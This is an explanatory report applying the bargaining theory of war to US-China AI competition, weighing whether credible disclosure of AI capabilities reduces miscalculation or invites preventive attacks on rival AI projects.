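# Private Information about AI Capabilities and the Risk of War between States

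## Why rational states fight, and what it means to be ahead in AI

The bargaining theory of war is a body of work in political science that treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states both want something, such as a piece of territory. They can fight over it or divide it, and the theorist's job is to explain why they did not divide it. A good deal of the answer turns on private information, which here means something that one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other side does not. (Resolve is how much cost a state will bear to get its way in a dispute.)

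The United States and China lead in AI, and both are interested in its military use. Much of what each can do with it is known only inside company laboratories and classified programs, so each government has to guess, in part, whether it is ahead or behind.

### The puzzle of costly war

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), is the standard statement of the problem. Wars are destructive, yet they keep happening. One explanation is that leaders are irrational, and another is that they enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon sets both aside and asks whether two states could still end up fighting if their leaders were rational and took all the losses into account. It seems they should not, because whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand and keep what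 the fighting destroyed.

Suppose two states, A and B, can split a territory in any proportion, and holding all of it is worth 1 to either state. If they fight, A has a 0.7 chance of winning the whole territory and B has a 0.3 chance, but each loses 0.1 by fighting, in the same units. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. Together they can expect only 0.8 from war, because fighting destroys 0.2 of the value they could have shared. A prefers any share above 0.6 to war. B prefers any share above 0.2, which means A's share must be below 0.8. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 to war, and this set of divisions is called the bargaining range.

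If A wins with probability p, and war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, the range of deals both prefer to war runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, so such a deal exists as long as war costs something. The states' relative strength only affects where the range lies. If A's chance of winning were 0.9 and war cost each side 0.1, the range would run from 0.8 to 1. B would have to accept much less, but both would still prefer a deal to a fight.

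A and B would both rather settle, even though each expects to gain more from war than it loses (0.7 against 0.1 for A, 0.3 against 0.1 for B). This undercuts a common-sense view that states go to war when each expects a net gain. The costs in the formula are relative to the stake, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if neither expects much damage.

Fearon's result needs only three assumptions. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, leaders must not be risk-seeking. A leader who prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a sure half might reject every deal (Hitler is the one possible case the article names). Third, the stake must be divisible. If two princes want a throne that only one can occupy, there might be no deal they would both accept, though Fearon doubts that many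 stakes are indivisible by nature, since states can add money or concessions on other issues.

### Why states miss the deal

If a deal nearly always exists, an explanation of war has to show what keeps the two sides from finding it or relying on it. Fearon thinks two obstacles matter most.

One reason rational states fight is the information problem: they fail to find a peaceful deal because they cannot credibly share private information. State A may not know how well state B's army would fight, or how much B would suffer before giving way. Asking does not help much, because B has an incentive to misrepresent, meaning that it can expect to gain by misleading A about its strength or resolve. A weak state may win concessions by looking strong, and a strong one may hide a weapon or plan that would lose its value if the enemy knew of it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully told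 the German ambassador in St. Petersburg that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Hidden strengths on both sides can produce mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. If A puts its chance at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, then A holds out for 0.6 of the territory and B for 0.5. Those demands add up to 1.1, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. Credible disclosure, which means revealing information in a way the rival has reason to believe, would solve this problem. A speech about the quality of one's forces is seldom credible, because a state with poor forces could give the same speech.

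The commitment problem can arise even when neither side has private information. The sides fail to make a peaceful deal because one of them will later have both the power and the motive to break it, and no court or police force can hold states to their promises. This matters most when states expect a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose A offers B a fair split today, and both know A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.7 to 0.9. B can foresee that A will then ask for more, and that no agreement A signs now will prevent this.

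B may therefore consider a preventive attack, which means attacking now because fighting after the power shift looks worse. Fearon adds that this can make sense even if B doesn't fear invasion, as long as it fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A. B doesn't have to be mistaken about anything, and the attack is rational partly because both states agree about who is growing stronger.

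A preemptive attacker believes that the other side is about to strike and tries to strike first, so it looks only days or hours ahead, whereas a preventive attacker may look years ahead. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.85 if it strikes first and only 0.55 if B does, with costs of 0.1 as before. A will then attack unless its share is at least 0.75, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 0.65. No division satisfies both, even though neither state is growing stronger or hiding anything. Fearon thinks such an extreme case is unlikely in practice. In his view, an advantage in striking first more often narrows the bargaining range and makes the other two problems harder to solve.

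Better information can resolve a disagreement between states about their strength, but it doesn't by itself make them keep their promises, and it may alert a rival to a power shift it hadn't noticed. Much of the argument about AI and war depends on this difference.

### What a lead in AI consists of

AI matters to this bargaining to the extent that it changes a state's chance of winning, the cost of a war, or what either side believes about them. This report focuses on AI standing, meaning how far a state is ahead of or behind a rival in AI, counting unreleased models, computing power and military use as well as public models. Outsiders can see some of these components far better than others.

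A state can easily assess a rival's public models, because anyone can pay for access and test them. It can test open-weight models more thoroughly, because the developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and others can run the model on their own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, about three weeks after Z.ai released it.

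A laboratory tests a model before selling it, may use it internally in the meantime, and may decide never to sell it. Outsiders learn about an unreleased model when the developer chooses to announce something, an employee talks, or a spy gets in.

Rival states can only partly observe computing power, meaning the specialized chips on which developers train and run models. Data centers are hard to conceal because they are large and use a lot of electricity. But a rival cannot tell from the number of chips what they are being used for, and official trade figures leave out smuggled chips.

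A state must also convert good models and plentiful chips into stronger armed forces. This conversion bears most directly on who would win a war, but it does not happen automatically and is probably the hardest part to observe from outside. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes China's policy of military-civil fusion, meant to speed technology such as AI to the People's Liberation Army. In the United States, the military was using Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal also observes that private laboratories hold most of the insight into new models' strengths and weaknesses, so a breakthrough could surprise even the laboratory's own government.

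All this makes AI hard to account for when assessing the military balance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call it a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles," and expect parties to disagree about its effect on the balance of power. They also take seriously the possibility that AI systems able to improve AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

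To gain an advantage of that kind, the United States or China would have to contend with the other's nuclear weapons. A nuclear state's usual safeguard is a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defense that stops every incoming missile. Others, including Fearon in later work that Rendall and colleagues discuss, expect countermeasures to defeat such efforts.

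### Where the United States and China stand

Segal describes the AI world as bipolar. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three, and the United States and China have remained first and second since. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones, whose developers keep the weights. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before.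 The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 93-day figure depends on when the lag is measured. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by one day every day, although neither model had changed, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. A government that measures the lag just after a Chinese release will find China closer than one that measures it just before.

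Other testers have estimated different lags. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found in the spring that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. In April, CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which was released in June, and found a lag of six months overall, matching an American model from December 2025. On cyber tasks the lag was four months, matching an American model from February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models.

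How far behind a model appears can depend a good deal on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's measure. But *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks, which are closer to what a military planner would care about.

The choice of unit matters too, because the same model can accurately be described as slightly behind in score and two months behind in time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, which sounds like parity. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported on launch day that the model had scored 55 on one widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Twelve days later, the same model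 was 64 days behind by Raschka's calculation.

All of these estimates put Chinese models behind American ones by less than a year, and an American lead of some months in public models is about as well supported as anything in this field. It is less clear how much of China's position rests on its own resources. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, distinguish homegrown capability, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, from capability that China derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If the United States could cut off these channels, the lag might grow, but its current size does not show by how much.

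The American lead over China is larger in computing power than in models. Segal gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work linked AI chips can do, and China 15 percent. Those shares date from May 2025, and both countries have built a great deal since. An observer could conclude that China is close behind or that the United States has a five-to-one advantage, depending on whether they compare models or chips. It is not obvious which comparison would better predict the course of a war.

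The leading laboratories also hold stronger models than the ones they have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier, with private models. This could be true in both the United States and China, so the real gap may be wider or narrower than the gap in published scores, and neither government can tell which from those scores.

Suppose the United States and China were bargaining over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Each would have to guess at part of the other's strength. If the stronger side proved its strength, its rival might drop a demand that would have led to war. But the same proof might convince the rival that it was falling behind for good and should act soon. When does credible disclosure of a state's AI standing prevent a war of miscalculation or a preventive attack, and when does it make one more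 likely?

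## The view that hidden AI strength causes miscalculation

The case for openness is older than AI. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey surveyed about three centuries of wars and concluded that they usually begin when two states disagree about which is stronger. He called war "a dispute about measurements," in a phrase that Kirkus Reviews quoted. If both sides know who would win, the weaker one can give way and avoid war, but if each expects to win, neither gives way.

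On this view, the greatest danger for the United States and China comes from what each does not know about the other's AI capabilities, and they would be less likely to fight if each could credibly disclose its own.

### Blainey's thesis

Blainey's main evidence is how leaders felt on the eve of war. According to a review for the Hoover Institution, Blainey found that they were typically optimistic, and concluded that war is highly likely when both sides expect an easy victory. Military strength is only one of seven factors that shape leaders' expectations. They also consider, for example, how outside powers will behave, how united each country is, and whether their economy can sustain the war. Fighting then settles the dispute that diplomacy could not, because it shows both sides who is stronger. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, Lehmann cites a recent example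 of misplaced optimism, Vladimir Putin's expectation that the 2022 invasion of Ukraine would be over in weeks.

Blainey also argued that, contrary to common belief, a clear preponderance of power is safer than a balance, because near-equals can easily disagree about who would win. By this reasoning, a long American lead in AI that China could see would be less dangerous than a short one that neither side could measure.

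Hindsight makes the thesis look stronger than it is, though, because every defeated state looks overoptimistic afterwards. A history of wars also leaves out the disputes that equally optimistic leaders settled, which statistical tests have to include. Leaders can also miss information that nobody is hiding. Lehmann describes Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker whose six-volume treatise predicted that an industrial war would be long and murderous, with soldiers dug into trenches along enormous fronts. It came out in English in 1899, and the policymakers of 1914 ignored it.

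### One demand, two possible rivals

Fearon agrees that conflicting estimates can leave no deal that both sides would accept, but thinks Blainey's explanation is incomplete. Blainey attributes the optimism to national moods with little basis in fact. Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree only if they have different information, since two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. He adds that war can also occur without a disagreement about strength, if one side doesn't know how little the other would settle for.

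Suppose again that A and B are dividing a territory worth 1, and that war costs each of them 0.1. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If B is weak, A would win a war with probability 0.7. But B may secretly have used AI to make its forces much stronger, in which case A would win with probability only 0.4.

War is worth 0.2 to a weak B, as it was to B in the earlier example, so A can take up to 0.8 without a fight. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong B, so A can take only up to 0.5 without a fight. These are the only two demands that make sense for A. A demand between the two would still lead a strong B to fight, and would take less from a weak B than it would concede.

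| A's demand | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 |
| 0.8 | B accepts, A gets 0.8 | B fights, A can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being strong. The larger demand gets A an average of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.8 − 0.5q, while the smaller one gets A 0.5 for certain. A therefore does better on average by making the larger demand whenever q is below 0.6.

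Say q is 0.3 and A has judged the odds correctly. A demands 0.8, which is worth 0.65 to it on average, and 30 percent of the time it faces a strong B, which fights. A knows this risk and is reasoning correctly when it accepts it, because its gain from a weak B outweighs the occasional war. With credible disclosure, A would ask a weak B for 0.8 and a strong B for 0.5. Both would accept, and the risk of war would fall from 30 percent to zero.

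The risk of war rises with q until q reaches 0.6. Above that point it drops to zero, because A safely asks for 0.5 whichever rival it faces. Disclosure cannot reduce the risk any further there, and would only let A learn when it could safely ask for more.

A is more willing to gamble when B's possible secret weapon is more powerful. A gambles when q is below d/(d + c), where d is the amount by which B's hidden strength would reduce A's chance of winning and c is the combined cost of war. In the example, that threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. If AI could instead cut A's chance from 0.7 to 0.1, d would be 0.6 and A would gamble at any q below 0.75. Playing safe would mean giving up more, because A would have to settle for 0.2 when it could have had 0.8 from a weak B. Higher costs of war make A more cautious. Slantchev (2014), in the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*,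 draws a similar lesson about weapons from a version of the model in which both sides are uncertain. He finds that an untested technology that might give one side a decisive advantage in battle can make war more likely.

### Why B cannot just say so

Asking B whether it is strong would not help A, because a weak B gets 0.2 if A knows the truth and 0.5 if A takes it for strong. A weak B will therefore say whatever a strong B would say. A learns nothing from the answer and still demands 0.8, so a strong B has to fight even if it told the truth. Fearon proves more generally that, as long as A doesn't choose between demands at random, announcements that don't themselves change B's payoff affect neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

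A strong B also has little reason to put effort into proving its strength. In this model it gets 0.5 whether it fights or settles, and A keeps everything that peace saves. That result depends on A making a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and in a more even negotiation B would get some of the benefit. Still, the side with the secret may not gain the most from revealing it.

To convince A of its strength, a strong B has to do something that a weak B would be unwilling or unable to copy. Fearon mentions building weapons and mobilizing troops, but warns that such signals can themselves create a real risk of war. A strong state may also prefer to look weak so that its enemy comes unprepared. In Slantchev's account, China did this in 1950, when it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea and surprised the advancing Americans.

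Fearon's main historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were nearly certain that they would win, and in the negotiations of 1903 they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how far a decade of reform had improved their own largely untested army. Most historians think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japan's troops, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have lost the advantage that made winning possible.

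Fearon is nevertheless unsure how many wars hidden military strength can explain. If it often mattered, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude that a rival who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders very often revise their view of a rival's resolve. This weakens the case for preventing war through openness about AI, because a state's AI capabilities mostly affect its strength rather than its resolve. The best reply is that AI may be harder to judge from outside than the armies and navies of the past.

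### Why AI makes the problem worse

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and is also hard to test. They say that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, lack scientific rigor and are often wrong. If two governments disagree about the balance of power as a result, both might go to war believing that they have a good chance of winning.

Their most worrying case is a secret cyberattack, in which one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. This fits the model closely. A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, while B, which is inside A's networks, knows that A's probability of winning is 0.4. B could prove its strength by revealing the intrusion, but A would then shut it out and B would lose its advantage. Japan faced the same difficulty with its war plan in 1904.

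Rendall and colleagues expect miscalculation to be especially likely in a crisis, when policymakers have to absorb large amounts of AI-generated data and decide quickly. They add that AI could help states or third parties spread deception and propaganda on a large scale. A government would then have to judge both its rival's strength and whether the reports it received were genuine.

Disclosure would not remove all of this disagreement. Fearon distinguishes leaders who disagree because they have different information from leaders who have the same information but disagree about what it means, since war is too complicated to predict. Sharing secrets helps the first group. But if the American and Chinese governments had identical test results and chip counts, their analysts could still disagree about how much these would matter in a war over Taiwan. No two states with AI this advanced have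 yet fought a war, so there is little experience to settle the argument.

### Kreps on the dangerous years before AGI

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to current policy. In one of its essays, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that states should worry less about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about the period before it. By AGI she means a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. In this period, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone," states are deeply uncertain about what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. "Uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation," she writes, and the longer the period lasts, the more chances states have to miscalculate.

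Kreps builds on the security dilemma, the idea that a state's efforts to protect itself can make others feel less safe. If a state cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defense or attack, it will assume it is for attack and acquire similar capabilities. She cites as a precedent the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The comparison is suggestive, but the Soviet Union was also acquiring its nuclear arsenal in those years. Relations may have become steadier afterwards more because both sides could retaliate than because they had better information.

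She argues that AI should be worse in this respect because the progress that matters lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Commercial developers also do much of the most advanced work, on timetables that may not match their governments'.

She concludes that a fast, visible advance to AGI could be safer than a slow, murky one. This assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and rival companies can follow progress through evidence such as published evaluations, model disclosures and the scale of computing power in use, without having to inspect each other's laboratories. Each side could then adjust its expectations gradually, with fewer shocks.

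The argument depends heavily on this assumption. Kreps's indicators cover public models and computing power reasonably well, but they reveal much less about the unreleased models and military use that could determine whether B is weak or strong. Kreps also concedes that a state may lose by being open if its rival stays secret, and that China, for example, might see an advantage in secrecy. She answers that even rivals want to avoid catastrophe, so they could proceed in small, verifiable steps, with measures such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware.

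Her second reason to welcome AGI is that it could help governments understand each other. A suitable system might forecast how sanctions would hurt the state imposing them, or whether a proxy conflict would spread. She expects states and companies to build their own systems, rather than share one run by the United Nations, and to agree on common protocols for the input assumptions and the format of the output. If rivals' forecasts began to converge, the disagreement that Blainey blames for war would shrink.

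This might well help two governments that have the same facts but read them differently. It would help less when one government hides facts from the other. A's system cannot tell a weak B from a strong one without accurate information about B's forces, and a weak B gains the same 0.3 whether it bluffs A's diplomats or A's software.

### Brundage's objection

In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself makes crises likely. One danger is a "flash war," by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated military systems could respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before any leader understands what is happening. This could happen even if neither side had misjudged the other's strength beforehand, so it is not obvious that disclosure would help.

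Brundage also fears that a state might attack a rival to stop it from gaining an intolerable capability, such as the power to neutralize the attacker's nuclear weapons. (He calls this preemptive war, but in Fearon's terms it is preventive.) During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their militaries. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. A state that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent might feel it has to act before it has good information.

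The two essays disagree more about pace than about openness. Brundage wants governments to verify each other's compliance with safety and security standards, and suggests that they notify each other before major model releases. He also expects outsiders to know roughly how much computing power each side has. But he doubts that this is enough, because outsiders can know where the chips are without knowing who controls them or how good the algorithms are.

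Kreps argues for hurrying because a shorter ambiguous period carries less total risk of war. To use invented numbers, if each ambiguous year carries a 2 percent risk, twenty such years carry a total risk of about 33 percent, and five years carry about 10 percent. But if hurrying raises the yearly risk to 8 percent, five years carry about 34 percent, so hurrying doesn't reduce the total. Nobody knows the real figures. The editors of Kreps and colleagues also ask whether competitive pressure would make states less transparent. If it does, a faster race would also undermine the assumption on which Kreps's argument rests.

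Kreps and Brundage also expected very different timetables. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, with partial versions sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has looked closer to Brundage's timetable. If the ambiguous period will be short anyway, there is less to gain by shortening it further, and Kreps's proposal is useful mainly for its transparency.

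Kreps can reply that a slow, fragmented path is dangerous too, because it could leave the world with many secretive "almost-AGIs" that fail unpredictably and that militaries might depend on for years. She wants armed forces to test their systems early and agree in advance on what to do when one misfires, which would also reduce the risk of a flash war. But such agreements take time. Brundage points out that the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and he saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare for a flash war.

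Her reply is stronger on deliberate attack. Brundage's attacker acts on a belief about how close its rival is to being able to neutralize nuclear weapons, and secrecy encourages it to assume the worst. If the rival is years away, visible progress could prevent a needless war. If the rival really is close, visible progress would confirm the attacker's fear. Kreps treats the temptation to strike early as a product of ambiguity, but in Fearon's theory a state can launch a preventive attack even when it correctly foresees how power will shift.

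## The view that a visible lead invites preventive attack

Blainey claims that the weaker side gives way once both sides know who would win. His claim concerns their current strength. If both also know that one of them will soon be far stronger, the other may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. On this view, a state that proves its lead in AI may give its rival a reason to attack.

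### A promise the stronger state will not keep

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that most explanations based on private information start from a model in which fully informed states never fight, and then add uncertainty. Such a model cannot explain why two states would fight even if each knew everything about the other. Yet 70 of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and by then both sides usually understood each other's strength and resolve quite well.

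Powell's main example is the lead-up to the Second World War. In the 1930s Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted, and made larger and larger concessions hoping to satisfy him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than they were willing to concede. A few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Learning more about Germany had made war more likely. Powell concedes that German doubts about British resolve could also explain the events of 1939, but finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive of 1940 that way.

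A power shift can produce the same result. Suppose a disputed territory yields a benefit of 1 each period, and both states value a benefit next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now. Owning the territory forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but only a 0.1 chance from next period on. The winner keeps the whole territory for good, and fighting a war lowers the declining state's total payoff by 3.5.

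Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3.5 = 1.5 to the declining state. Attacking next period would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 3.5 = −2.5, so it would then settle for nothing rather than fight. If the rising state sets the terms then, it will offer nothing. The most the rising state can offer today is everything the territory yields this period, which is worth 1. The declining state attacks because 1.5 is more than 1.

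Both sides lose by going to war. If the rising state also loses 3.5 from the fighting, the two together get only 3 out of a possible 10. The rising state would gladly promise its rival a third of the territory forever, worth about 3.3, and the rival would accept if it could believe the promise. But both know that next period the rising state could take everything without a fight.

### How far and how fast power must shift

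The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight periods, by 0.05 each time. Next period, war will still be worth 0.45 × 10 − 3.5 = 1 to the declining state, so its rival will have to leave it at least that much. Peace is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 today, which is more than the 1.5 it could get by attacking. The declining state ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but the rising state can make enough concessions along the way to prevent an attack.

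The original example also depends on the rising state dictating terms after the shift. If the declining state could make the final offer instead, it could keep 1, worth 0.9 today, because the rising state could expect at most 9 from a war, even if it lost nothing by fighting. Peace would again be worth up to 1.9, and the declining state would not attack.

Powell's general condition is stricter, because it has to hold whoever makes the offers. The states fight if the amount the rising state can secure by fighting grows by more from one period to the next than peace saves. Suppose war costs each state only 1. Fighting today is worth 4 to either state. Next period it will be worth 8 to the rising state, or 7.2 in today's terms, a gain of 3.2. Peace saves only 2, the combined cost of war. The best deal the rising state can credibly offer its rival is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, less than the 4 the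 rival can get by attacking.

If both states care nearly as much about the future as about the present, the condition becomes simpler. The states fight if Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the stake that war destroys and Δ is the jump in the rising state's chance of winning. A war that destroys a fifth of the stake requires a jump of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the stake, no jump is large enough to guarantee a fight, so the prospect of nuclear retaliation matters a great deal to this argument.

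Powell applies the same condition to disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Concessions in such a dispute can lead to war if one of them shifts the balance of power abruptly, but they need not if they are made in a series of small steps. Taiwan might be an example. If control of its chip factories would decide who builds the most advanced AI, a settlement over Taiwan would also change both sides' standing in AI, and neither could easily promise not to use the advantage.

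A state may also consider attacking a rival it can deter, if deterrence costs too much. Powell cites President Eisenhower's 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the growing Soviet nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it might have to consider starting a war at the best moment, though it never started one. An AI race that requires ever more spending on chips could create a similar temptation, although the chips would also have commercial uses, unlike Eisenhower's bombers.

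### Why AI might produce such a shift

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (September 2025), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies both of Fearon's problems to AI and concludes that the commitment problem is more important. States keep agreements largely because other countries can punish them for cheating by withholding trade or military cooperation. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such punishment, so it could break any promise it had made while gaining that advantage. Its rivals would know this beforehand.

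Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would more likely than not gain such an advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent new weapons or undermine its rivals' secure second strike. Delaney thinks other countries would much rather accept the leader's superintelligence than risk a nuclear war if the leader could somehow guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone.

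Private information plays a smaller part in Delaney's account, partly because spies inside a rival's leading project could learn a lot about its capabilities and plans. Delaney thinks more common knowledge about the most advanced AI would probably make war less likely, other things being equal, but is unsure because a government that learned more about its rival's progress might become more worried.

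In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument against an American crash program to build superintelligence first. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Advocates of such a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner complete military dominance, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They argue that China and Russia would then understand this too, and would see an American project as a threat to their survival. The two countries might attack data centers and chip factories before the United States could finish.

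They add that American advocates have given rivals reason for alarm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991." A Chinese planner who reads this learns something about how the United States might use a lead in AI, as well as how large that lead might become.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that started the race. The state might keep its project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think the project would be too large to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, which requires a close race.

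Blainey, by contrast, thought a close balance was more dangerous than a clear lead. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that China would be less tempted to attack if it had proof that it was only a few months behind, and more tempted if it had proof that it could never catch up. If they are right, a disclosure could raise or lower the risk of war, depending on what it reveals.

An attacker would not have to start an all-out war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might try cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would limit its response to avoid something worse. They think that the availability of non-nuclear options might actually make an attack more likely, since a government could persuade itself that the fighting would stay contained. (Like Brundage, they and Delaney call such an attack preemptive rather than preventive.)

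### Sabotage as a deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and current Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang want to use the same threat to keep the peace. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) forecasts that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone. It predicts that they will therefore stop the rival by force, through cyberattacks on its data centers or physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure it needs to train its models.

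Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI states. If each state knows that the others would sabotage its bid for dominance, it has little to gain by making one.

The earlier example shows why this could work. If the declining state attacks, the rising state gets 0.5 × 10 − 3.5 = 1.5. If the rising state gives up its expected gain in power, its rival needs only 1.5 to stay at peace, and the rising state can keep up to 8.5. So the rising state should prefer to stop, provided its rival can see that it has stopped and will be able to tell if it starts again.

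The proposal therefore depends on states being able to see each other's projects, because a state might detect a bid for dominance too late to stop it, or attack over a bid it only imagined. But the information that makes the threat credible also helps the attacker, since a government that reveals which data centers train its best models shows its rival where to strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay replying to Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Restraint, however, requires each side to trust the other's promises, and Powell's argument starts from the difficulty of doing that.

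### Stokes on American strikes against China

Most of these arguments concern a Chinese or Russian attack on an American project. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also considers American action against a Chinese one. Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama, thinks that although the United States is ahead for now, a surprise breakthrough could put China close to AGI first. The report recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop this.

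The possible measures range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on the forceful ones. Stokes says a state that is behind could sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." Stokes also says that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

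Stokes considers bombing much riskier. It would cross a major threshold in US-China relations, and the agencies planning it would have to consider whether it would lead to a general war. Stokes asks the government to prepare for the decision and does not call for strikes now. Even so, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be the height of recklessness.

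Conventional weapons can reach data centers. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of what would follow a strike on Chinese or American soil.

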